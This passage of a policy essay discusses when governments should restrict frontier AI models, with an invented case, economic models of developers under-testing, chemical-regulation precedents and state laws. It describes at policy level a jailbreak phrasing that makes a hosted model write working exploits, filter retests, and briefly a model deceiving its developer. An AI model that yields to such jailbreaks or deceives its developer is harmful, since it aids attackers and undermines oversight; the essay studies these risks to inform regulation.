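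The release dates are better evidence. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 48 days after Fable 5 went on sale, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. That gap is still large, since K3 finished AISI's 32-step range only once in ten attempts. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's July estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Restricting the best American model may therefore delay wider access to similar abilities by about half a year, or less if a rival sells similar help behind weak safeguards.

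The reply to the objection is that defenders can use those months to repair their software, though how much they repair depends on more than time. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, about 6%. If those patches took two months, the other 1,499 would take more than two and a half years at the same pace. That estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the flaws had only recently been reported, most were not working exploits, and maintainers can fix the worst first. But it supports Krikorian's view that the scarce resource is people to sort and patch the flaws.

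Delay is therefore most useful when defenders can use the model and attackers can't. Before June, Project Glasswing gave defenders this advantage by releasing Mythos to selected organisations first. The June order stopped that work along with everything else, which wasted part of the delay. CNAS suggests that the government should also help likely targets strengthen their systems. Funding for open-source maintainers could reasonably be a condition of imposing a restriction that lasts months.

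### Open weights

Any restriction has to come before a model's weights are published, because patches, identity checks and expiry dates do nothing about copies that other people already hold. Theft can also put copies beyond the developer's control. RAND counted at least one case by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

*Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay, would require extraordinary evidence to block a release, but accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open weights. These positions are hard to reconcile, because waiting for very strong evidence is safe when officials can act later, and they can't once the weights are public. A narrow born-secret rule would avoid much of this problem by keeping new weights confidential for a few weeks of testing, while the developer could still sell hosted access.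 Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar middle position, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The time before publication is an obvious candidate, because the developer still holds all the copies. Hardware may be another. Hedlin notes that some open models need specialised equipment and others run on a personal device. Chip controls could therefore hinder a company that wants to serve the largest models to many users, but they would not affect a small model running on a laptop.

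In an August essay in Just Security, Hedlin accepts that export controls may buy time but doubts they can succeed when people all over the world adapt and share models. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, so that people who want open models have an alternative to Chinese ones, which make up most of the capable open models. The American models would have to be safe mainly because they lack dangerous capabilities, rather than because they refuse harmful requests.

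### Ending a restriction

The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement but left Anthropic unsure of its position. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Under a better rule, lifting a restriction would close the case, and officials would need a new finding to impose another.

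Each restriction should start with an expiry date, and the more disruptive the restriction, the sooner it should expire. A hold on a public service might last 72 hours and a partial restriction 30 days. Six months is reasonable for an order to protect weights, because it hardly affects customers. Officials could renew any restriction, but only with fresh evidence that the danger remains.

A repaired model can pass a retest and still be vulnerable. If a jailbreak fails 500 times against a new filter, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. This is a 95% upper limit, estimated by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer should suspend accounts that keep trying. Testers should also vary the language and the disguise, because 500 copies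 of one prompt are little evidence that the filter would block a different one. They should measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because a filter that refuses nearly everything would pass the jailbreak test.

Officials should also review a restriction when a comparable model becomes public. The 2025 control on weights exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, so closed models would have become exempt as open models improved, without a new decision.

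Anthropic's draft scale applies the same idea to a jailbreak. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same output scores 0 because every scanner detects it. For a restriction on a whole model, "comparable" should mean similar results on the same test at a similar cost.

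Finally, officials should record why they imposed, renewed or ended a restriction. Whoever decides on a renewal needs to know the original concern and what would have resolved it. Customers also need part of the record. They had no notice of the June controls and no say in them, and Spencer Fane now advises companies to require notice in their contracts with AI suppliers.

### An invented case

Suppose Congress has given an agency these powers, and an imaginary American company, Alder, is about to release a hosted model called Alder 4.

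On 1 March 2027, Alder's testers switch off the safeguards on its new model, Alder 4, and it crosses a hardened cyber range in 9 of 10 runs. Neither Alder's previous model nor any open-weight model has done this. Alder reports the result the next day. On 5 March the agency classes the ability as grave and issues an order that expires on 5 September. The order requires Alder to take the weights off researchers' own machines, cap outgoing data and shorten the list of staff with access. It also forbids Alder to publish the weights or send them abroad. Outside testers find that the safeguards hold, so Alder 4 goes on sale on 5 April.

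At 10 am on Wednesday 14 April, a rival sends the agency full transcripts and a phrasing that gets the public version to write working exploits. The agency opens a 72-hour review and orders Alder to divert coding and security requests to its older model in the meantime. By Friday evening, an independent team has used the phrasing to get working exploits for 7 of 10 test flaws. The best open-weight model can exploit only one of them.

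On Saturday morning, before the hold lapses, the agency replaces it with a 30-day order that runs until 17 May. Customers whose identity Alder has verified, including most of those abroad, get the coding functions back. Alder's staff of any nationality also get them back, provided Alder logs their use. The agency publishes its reasons, leaving out the phrasing, and Alder sends them to its customers.

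Alder submits a new filter on 26 April. It fails the retest three days later because the original request still works in Portuguese, though no longer in English. A second filter arrives on 6 May and stops all 500 varied attempts, while the share of harmless coding requests blocked rises from 2% to 3%. Another team, using its own methods, also fails to get past the filter. The agency lifts the access order on Friday 14 May, three days early.

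The order on the weights stays in force because the repair changed the filter and not the model. In August a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that crosses the same range in 8 of 10 runs at a similar cost. The agency confirms the result on 20 August and lets the order lapse on 5 September, explaining in a note that attackers can now download much the same ability. By then Alder 5 can do things that neither model can, and its weights are under a separate order.

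## Why developers may test less, and how a rule can prevent it

Alder, the imaginary company, tested its model with the safeguards off and reported the result the next day. The agency then issued a six-month order on its weights. If Alder had skipped the test, or run it with poor tools on a small budget, the agency would have had no grounds for that order until someone else found the ability. Under-evaluation means testing too little, too weakly or too late to find an ability that would trigger restrictions. A rule that ties heavy restrictions to test results gives developers an incentive to under-evaluate, whether or not any of them act on it.

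### Why a seller may prefer not to know

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines this problem for a seller who can test a product's quality for free. If the law lets the seller hide the result, buyers who hear nothing assume the worst, because the seller would have announced a good result. The seller therefore tests and publishes. If the law requires the seller to disclose any result it has, buyers take silence to mean that the seller never tested, and they treat the product as average. The seller can then be better off not testing, so the disclosure duty may leave buyers knowing less than they would without it.

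Testing usually costs something, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let that cost differ between firms. Write π(*h*) for a firm's profit when everyone knows that its product will do an expected amount of harm *h*. If the firm must disclose what it learns, a test is worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to it. The first term is the firm's average profit if it tests, and the second is its profit if it doesn't and buyers assume average harm. The difference is positive in their model, so some firms still test. But a test is worth more to a firm that may hide a bad result, because buyers can't distinguish it from a firm that never looked. Fewer firms therefore test under a disclosure duty. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra testing outweighs the hidden results.

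Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on gathering information, and that requiring them to disclose it is socially desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating. In their example, a homeowner suspects, after ten years in a house, that there is water under the foundations. If the homeowner must disclose any survey, they may do better not to commission one and to sell the house as an ordinary one. The duty to disclose then deters the sellers with the most reason to investigate.

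Like the homeowner, an AI developer often has some idea of what a test will find, because it has tested smaller versions of the model and watched its own staff use the new one. Its incentive to avoid testing can also be stronger than in these economic models. Polinsky and Shavell assume that buyers treat an untested product as average, so a good result raises its price. But a rule that restricts only AI models with bad results leaves untested ones unrestricted, so a good result gains the developer nothing.

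### The record in chemicals

The same incentive exists in chemical regulation, where the harm also falls largely on people who know little about the product. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of chemicals in commerce. American courts generally made victims prove that a product had caused their illness, which they could seldom do without studies, so a company that did no research could usually avoid liability. Testing was also expensive, with a single cancer study costing $2–4 million by 1996, and the results might give victims the evidence they needed.

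Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) also requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it "obtains information" reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The agency's guidance allows 30 days in most cases, according to its *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*. The duty begins only when the company has the information, and section 8(e) doesn't require anyone to look for it. Wagner observed that a company reporting bad results could expect a demand for more tests or lengthy proceedings over market restrictions, while one that had never investigated would probably escape attention.

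This is good evidence that the incentive exists but weak evidence of how much testing section 8(e) prevented. Cost and indifferent customers also explain why companies tested so little, and Wagner concludes only that disclosure duties do not encourage research on a large share of products.

Requiring tests seems to work much better. Wagner cites a National Research Council study that found enough data to at least partly assess the hazards of 94% of pesticides, 92% of drugs and 95% of food additives, all of which faced safety regulation. For largely unregulated chemicals, the figure was only about 10%. Part of that gap would probably exist without testing requirements, because drug and pesticide makers have to study what their products do to living things anyway, but a gap of more than 80 percentage points is hard to explain without them.

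Companies that do test may still not report what they find. EPA accused DuPont of repeatedly failing to report information about PFOA, a chemical used to make some Teflon products, between June 1981 and March 2001. The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 a day after that, so a single violation lasting the whole period could have cost about $180 million. According to a timeline by the campaign group EWG (2021), DuPont paid $10.25 million in 2005, after an attorney, Rob Bilott, gave the agency secret company documents in 2001.

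### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model earns its developer 100 if unrestricted and 40 if restricted. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is above the threshold, and a test costs 2. A weak test costs the same but misses half of the models above the threshold.

| What the developer does | What the rule does | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
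| Tests honestly | Restricts models found above the threshold | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 2 | 80 |
| Does not test | Leaves untested models alone | 100 | 100 |
| Does not test | Treats untested models as above the threshold | 40 | 40 |
| Tests weakly | Accepts the result | 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 − 2 | 89 |
| Tests weakly | Audits catch half the misses and officials restrict those models | 0.775 × 100 + 0.225 × 40 − 2 | 84.5 |
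| Tests weakly | The same, plus a fine of 60 for each miss caught | 84.5 − 0.075 × 60 | 80 |

If the rule leaves untested models alone, honest testing leaves the developer 20 worse off. If the rule treats them as above the threshold, testing yields 80 and skipping the test yields 40. The developer can no longer sell an untested model as an ordinary one, as the homeowner could with an uninspected house. It would skip the test only if it were at least 97% sure that the model was above the threshold, and it would then have to accept the restriction anyway.

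Weak testing is harder to prevent. Let *R* be what a restriction costs the developer (60 here), *a* the chance that an audit catches a miss, and *F* the fine. Each miss saves the developer *R* and costs it *a* × (*R* + *F*) on average, so the gain disappears when

*F* = *R* × (1 − *a*) / *a*

The fine must be 60 if audits catch half the misses and 540 if they catch one in ten. The larger fine is more than five times what the model could earn without restrictions. Courts may be unwilling to impose it, so better audits are more useful than harsher penalties written into the rule.

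A milder restriction also reduces the incentive to cheat. If the order covered only the model's riskiest functions and the restricted model still earned 70, honest testing would yield 89 and weak testing 93.5. The gain from cheating would fall from 9 to 4.5, and a fine of 30 would remove it. Narrow restrictions therefore make honest results more likely, and they also disrupt customers less.

The example assumes that auditors can tell a weak test from an honest one that failed to find an ability. In practice, a later team with better tools will often find abilities that careful testers missed. Fining developers for every missed ability would punish honest ones too, so a fine should depend on how the developer tested and reported.

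### Ways of testing too little

A developer can under-evaluate a model while running plenty of tests.

- **Weak elicitation.** Testers give the model few attempts, a small token budget or no useful tools, or they leave its refusals on.
- **Late testing.** Employees use a model for months before anyone tests it properly, or outside testers get it a few days before a release date that nobody wants to move.
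- **Narrow scope.** The developer tests for one danger, or one form of it, and leaves out a closely related one. Polinsky and Shavell give an everyday parallel: US rules made bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and did not require them to test the durability of the cables.
- **Vague reporting.** The developer publishes a conclusion such as "below our threshold" without the score, the number of runs or the settings.

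We would expect a seller that chooses its own test to report the results vaguely. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve the information by raising the standard for certification. A pass doesn't show how close the model came to failing, which matters a great deal when the next model may be only two months away.

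### What reviews of AI developers have found

Published reviews have found gaps of several of these kinds. None of the reviews below establishes that a developer left a gap on purpose.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, has examined two of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to surveys like those Anthropic had relied on. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The argument was too narrow, since a company's models can make its researchers much faster while still being far from replacing them.

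Outside review seems to have improved that report. METR (2026) published one review of the original and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's next risk report, from August, had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. There are several innocent explanations. The report covered events only up to 15 July (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and progress was speeding up. Anthropic had also revised its definition of the relevant threshold that month, and nobody has a settled way to measure this kind of acceleration. The company gave METR internal data for a separate assessment that month, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the problem. But it also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers outside the company can't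 tell which explanation is right.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A right to request a review gives little protection if nobody is required to use it.

The short time that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 is an example of late testing, but a crowded release schedule would explain it as well as reluctance would. Charnock and colleagues describe other obstacles unrelated to motive. Testers who can use only the public product may hit request limits and get too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Setting up deeper access takes staff the developer may not have.

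Officials who find a gap should order a better test, whatever caused the gap. Before accusing a developer of deliberately testing too little, they would need evidence such as deleted runs, a budget cut after an alarming early score, or a written warning from staff that managers ignored.

### Making the model less capable

A developer can also stay below a threshold by removing the relevant ability from its model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse, and there is no evidence that it was trying to avoid a legal threshold.

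The figures do show how such a threshold could mislead. If a rule had set the threshold at 85% on that test, the change would have moved the model from above it to below it, although the model remained far more capable than its predecessor. The predecessor's score is a useful check, because a model that falls just short of the threshold after a jump of 48 percentage points deserves a closer look than one whose score has been stable for a year.

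A rule should reward real removal of the ability, provided that further training on a modest amount of attack material doesn't bring it back. If the score returns to 90% after a day's training, officials should treat the model as if the developer had removed nothing. Removal also deprives defenders of help with the same tasks.

### Reasons to test anyway

The worked example leaves out some reasons developers have to test thoroughly, which are probably strongest for cyber abilities. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to the people who have to fix them, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supply less restricted versions of their models to approved defenders. A company that didn't fully elicit its model's cyber skills would understate one of the model's selling points. There is no comparable market for help with making a pathogen, so under-evaluation is a bigger worry in biology.

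Liability and reputation also give developers a reason to test. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would eventually cost the developer *L* in lawsuits and lost trust, and that a restriction would prevent this. Not testing then yields 100 − 0.3 × *L*, which is worse than the 80 from honest testing once *L* exceeds about 67. That is a large loss, equal to two thirds of everything the model could earn.

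Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers know they will be compensated. This result applies poorly to AI. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not be a customer of the model's developer, and it may never learn which model they used. It would have the same problem proving causation as the victims of toxic chemicals Wagner discusses.

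OpenAI restricted its own work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 before it was sure of the Critical rating, which is the best evidence against the view that developers act only in their commercial interest. But its framework still allowed it to sell a Critical model, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of what developers would do if the same finding could shut them out of foreign markets.

### When the law gets in the evaluators' way

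Export law may cause some under-evaluation. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that getting permission to share controlled biological information with a foreign colleague can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company in a hurry can limit the testing to Americans, which shuts out many of the leading experts, or it can test less.

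How serious this is depends on which rules apply. The Commerce Department requires no licence to share some of this information with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. Under the stricter arms export rules, the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. Another Commerce rule forbids Americans to help develop biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule shouldn't cover someone who tests a model by asking it for weapons advice, but the department has not said so, and a cautious tester might worry about going to prison.

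OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were a roadblock to safety testing, and asked for a general authorisation. Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe any test that a company dropped because of the controls, so nobody can say how much testing the rules have prevented. Both departments can also issue authorisations lasting several years, which an established developer could arrange in advance but a new evaluator brought in at short notice could not.

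The same law gives developers a reason to test. A developer may break the law if its released model gives controlled information to foreigners, and it can't filter such answers without first finding them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose keeping that liability but exempting the testing. The exemption would cover approved organisations that screen their staff, use foreign experts only from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits. This seems sensible, and officials could issue the guidance without waiting for Congress.

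### Requiring the test and specifying it

Polinsky and Shavell note that a disclosure duty would have no drawback if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. Regulators can't do that, because they don't know what a proper test costs each firm. They know more about the cost of cyber evaluations, because the price of a run is public. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy typically costs $168, so a hundred runs would cost less than $17,000 before staff time. A developer could hardly argue that a high minimum number of runs was too expensive.

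An elicitation standard should address each form of under-evaluation. It would set a minimum budget and number of attempts, and require tests with the safeguards off and after some further training. It would also require results at several budgets, so readers can see whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. Developers would have to test at fixed points in development and report every run. They should also keep a frozen copy of each tested version. Charnock and colleagues stress that outsiders need lasting access to the same model to repeat a result, and an audit would be impossible without that access.

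The rule should state explicitly that an untested model counts as above the threshold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found in experiments that people often fail to assume that silence hides bad news, although in theory they should. A busy official looking at an empty field in a form may make the same mistake.

Wagner proposed a similar presumption for chemicals. If a company had not done minimal safety testing, courts would presume that its product had caused the victim's illness, and the company would have to prove otherwise. A company that had tested comprehensively and found little risk would get immunity, even if later research showed harm. The presumption suits AI well, but the immunity is too generous because a model's abilities can grow after release. Thorough testing should protect a developer from fines over what the tests missed, but officials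 must still be able to restrict the model.

Wagner also accepted that, under the chemical proposal, a company whose first test gave a worrying result would have no duty to run a second. An AI rule should avoid this weakness by requiring a more demanding test when the required one flags a model.

### Testing by governments, outsiders and rivals

Government and third-party testers have less reason to overlook problems, provided the developer doesn't choose and pay them. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, describes how companies have delayed liability by controlling research on their own products. A developer that could pick its evaluator, limit the questions and approve the final text would have the same kind of control.

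Rivals are an underrated source of tests. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) argue in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that firms have an incentive to expose competitors' violations, and that testing by a regulator can crowd out testing by rivals and even reduce efforts to comply. They favour a regulator that only verifies the evidence rivals bring, at least in industries with a moderate number of strong brands. Frontier AI looks roughly like such an industry, and the June finding against Fable 5 came from a rival.

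But a rival can usually test only the public product. It may find a jailbreak, as Amazon did, but it can't measure what the model does with its safeguards off or test an unreleased model. Officials therefore need their own access to test abilities, but could rely much more on rivals to test safeguards.

### Amnesty for prompt reports

Chemical regulation offers a precedent for a safe harbour, a promise of lighter treatment for those who come forward. By 1991 companies were complaining that EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files for studies they should have reported. The agency offered a one-time deal in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that audited its files would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. Companies that stayed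 out faced the ordinary penalties and a warning that the agency would actively pursue violations. By 1996 EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies.

A company reached the cap at 167 unreported animal studies and paid nothing more for any beyond that. This was lenient towards the worst offenders, but it also gave them the most reason to report all their studies, and the agency wanted the data more than the money.

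A safe harbour for AI could work similarly. A developer that finds a dangerous ability and reports it within 24 hours would pay no fine for having missed it earlier. It would know beforehand which temporary restrictions to expect, and would still face restrictions if the ability was serious. The protection should apply only if the original test met the elicitation standard and nobody else had already reported the ability. Otherwise a developer could test weakly before release, earn money for some months, and then report what it had found without penalty.

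A reporting duty also helps only if somebody reads the reports. Anonymous EPA scientists told The Intercept (2021) that notices of substantial risk had not reached the databases that chemical assessors used most. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog by reviewing more than 3,000 notices, over 900 of which it sent to other parts of the agency. CAISI's small staff could fall behind much faster.

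Developers must also know what to report. In comments printed in EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, the chemical company 3M complained that the guidance was ambiguous and scattered after nearly fifty years. EPA agreed that the guidance needed an update.

### Employees and false statements

A test that nobody ran is harder for an auditor to detect than a buried result, because it leaves little evidence. The employees who proposed the test are the most likely to know it was skipped. Under the chemical rules, staff who pass on risk information through a proper internal procedure have done their duty, while the officers who run that procedure remain personally liable for telling the agency. If the company decides not to report, it must tell the employee and mention the employee's legal right to go to the agency directly. A developer's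 evaluation staff should have the same right when managers cut a test short.

State law already covers some of this. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois law penalises false statements too.

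These penalties are small compared with the stakes. If one unit in the worked example were worth $10 million, it would take a $600 million fine to remove the gain from weak testing. Penalties for false statements also require a clear statement by the developer. A company that tests weakly, describes its tests accurately and concludes that it found nothing alarming has not lied. An elicitation standard would change that because developers would have to certify that they had met it, and proving that a certificate is false is much easier than proving that a report's tone is misleading.

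The state reporting duties have a similar gap. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. California's definition covers events such as actual harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test. A model getting through a hardened cyber range for the first time is not such an event, so the developer does not have to report the result as an incident. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but they largely decide how to carry out those assessments.

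SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach that threshold. A developer might therefore not have to report to California on a model near the frontier, regardless of how it tested the model.
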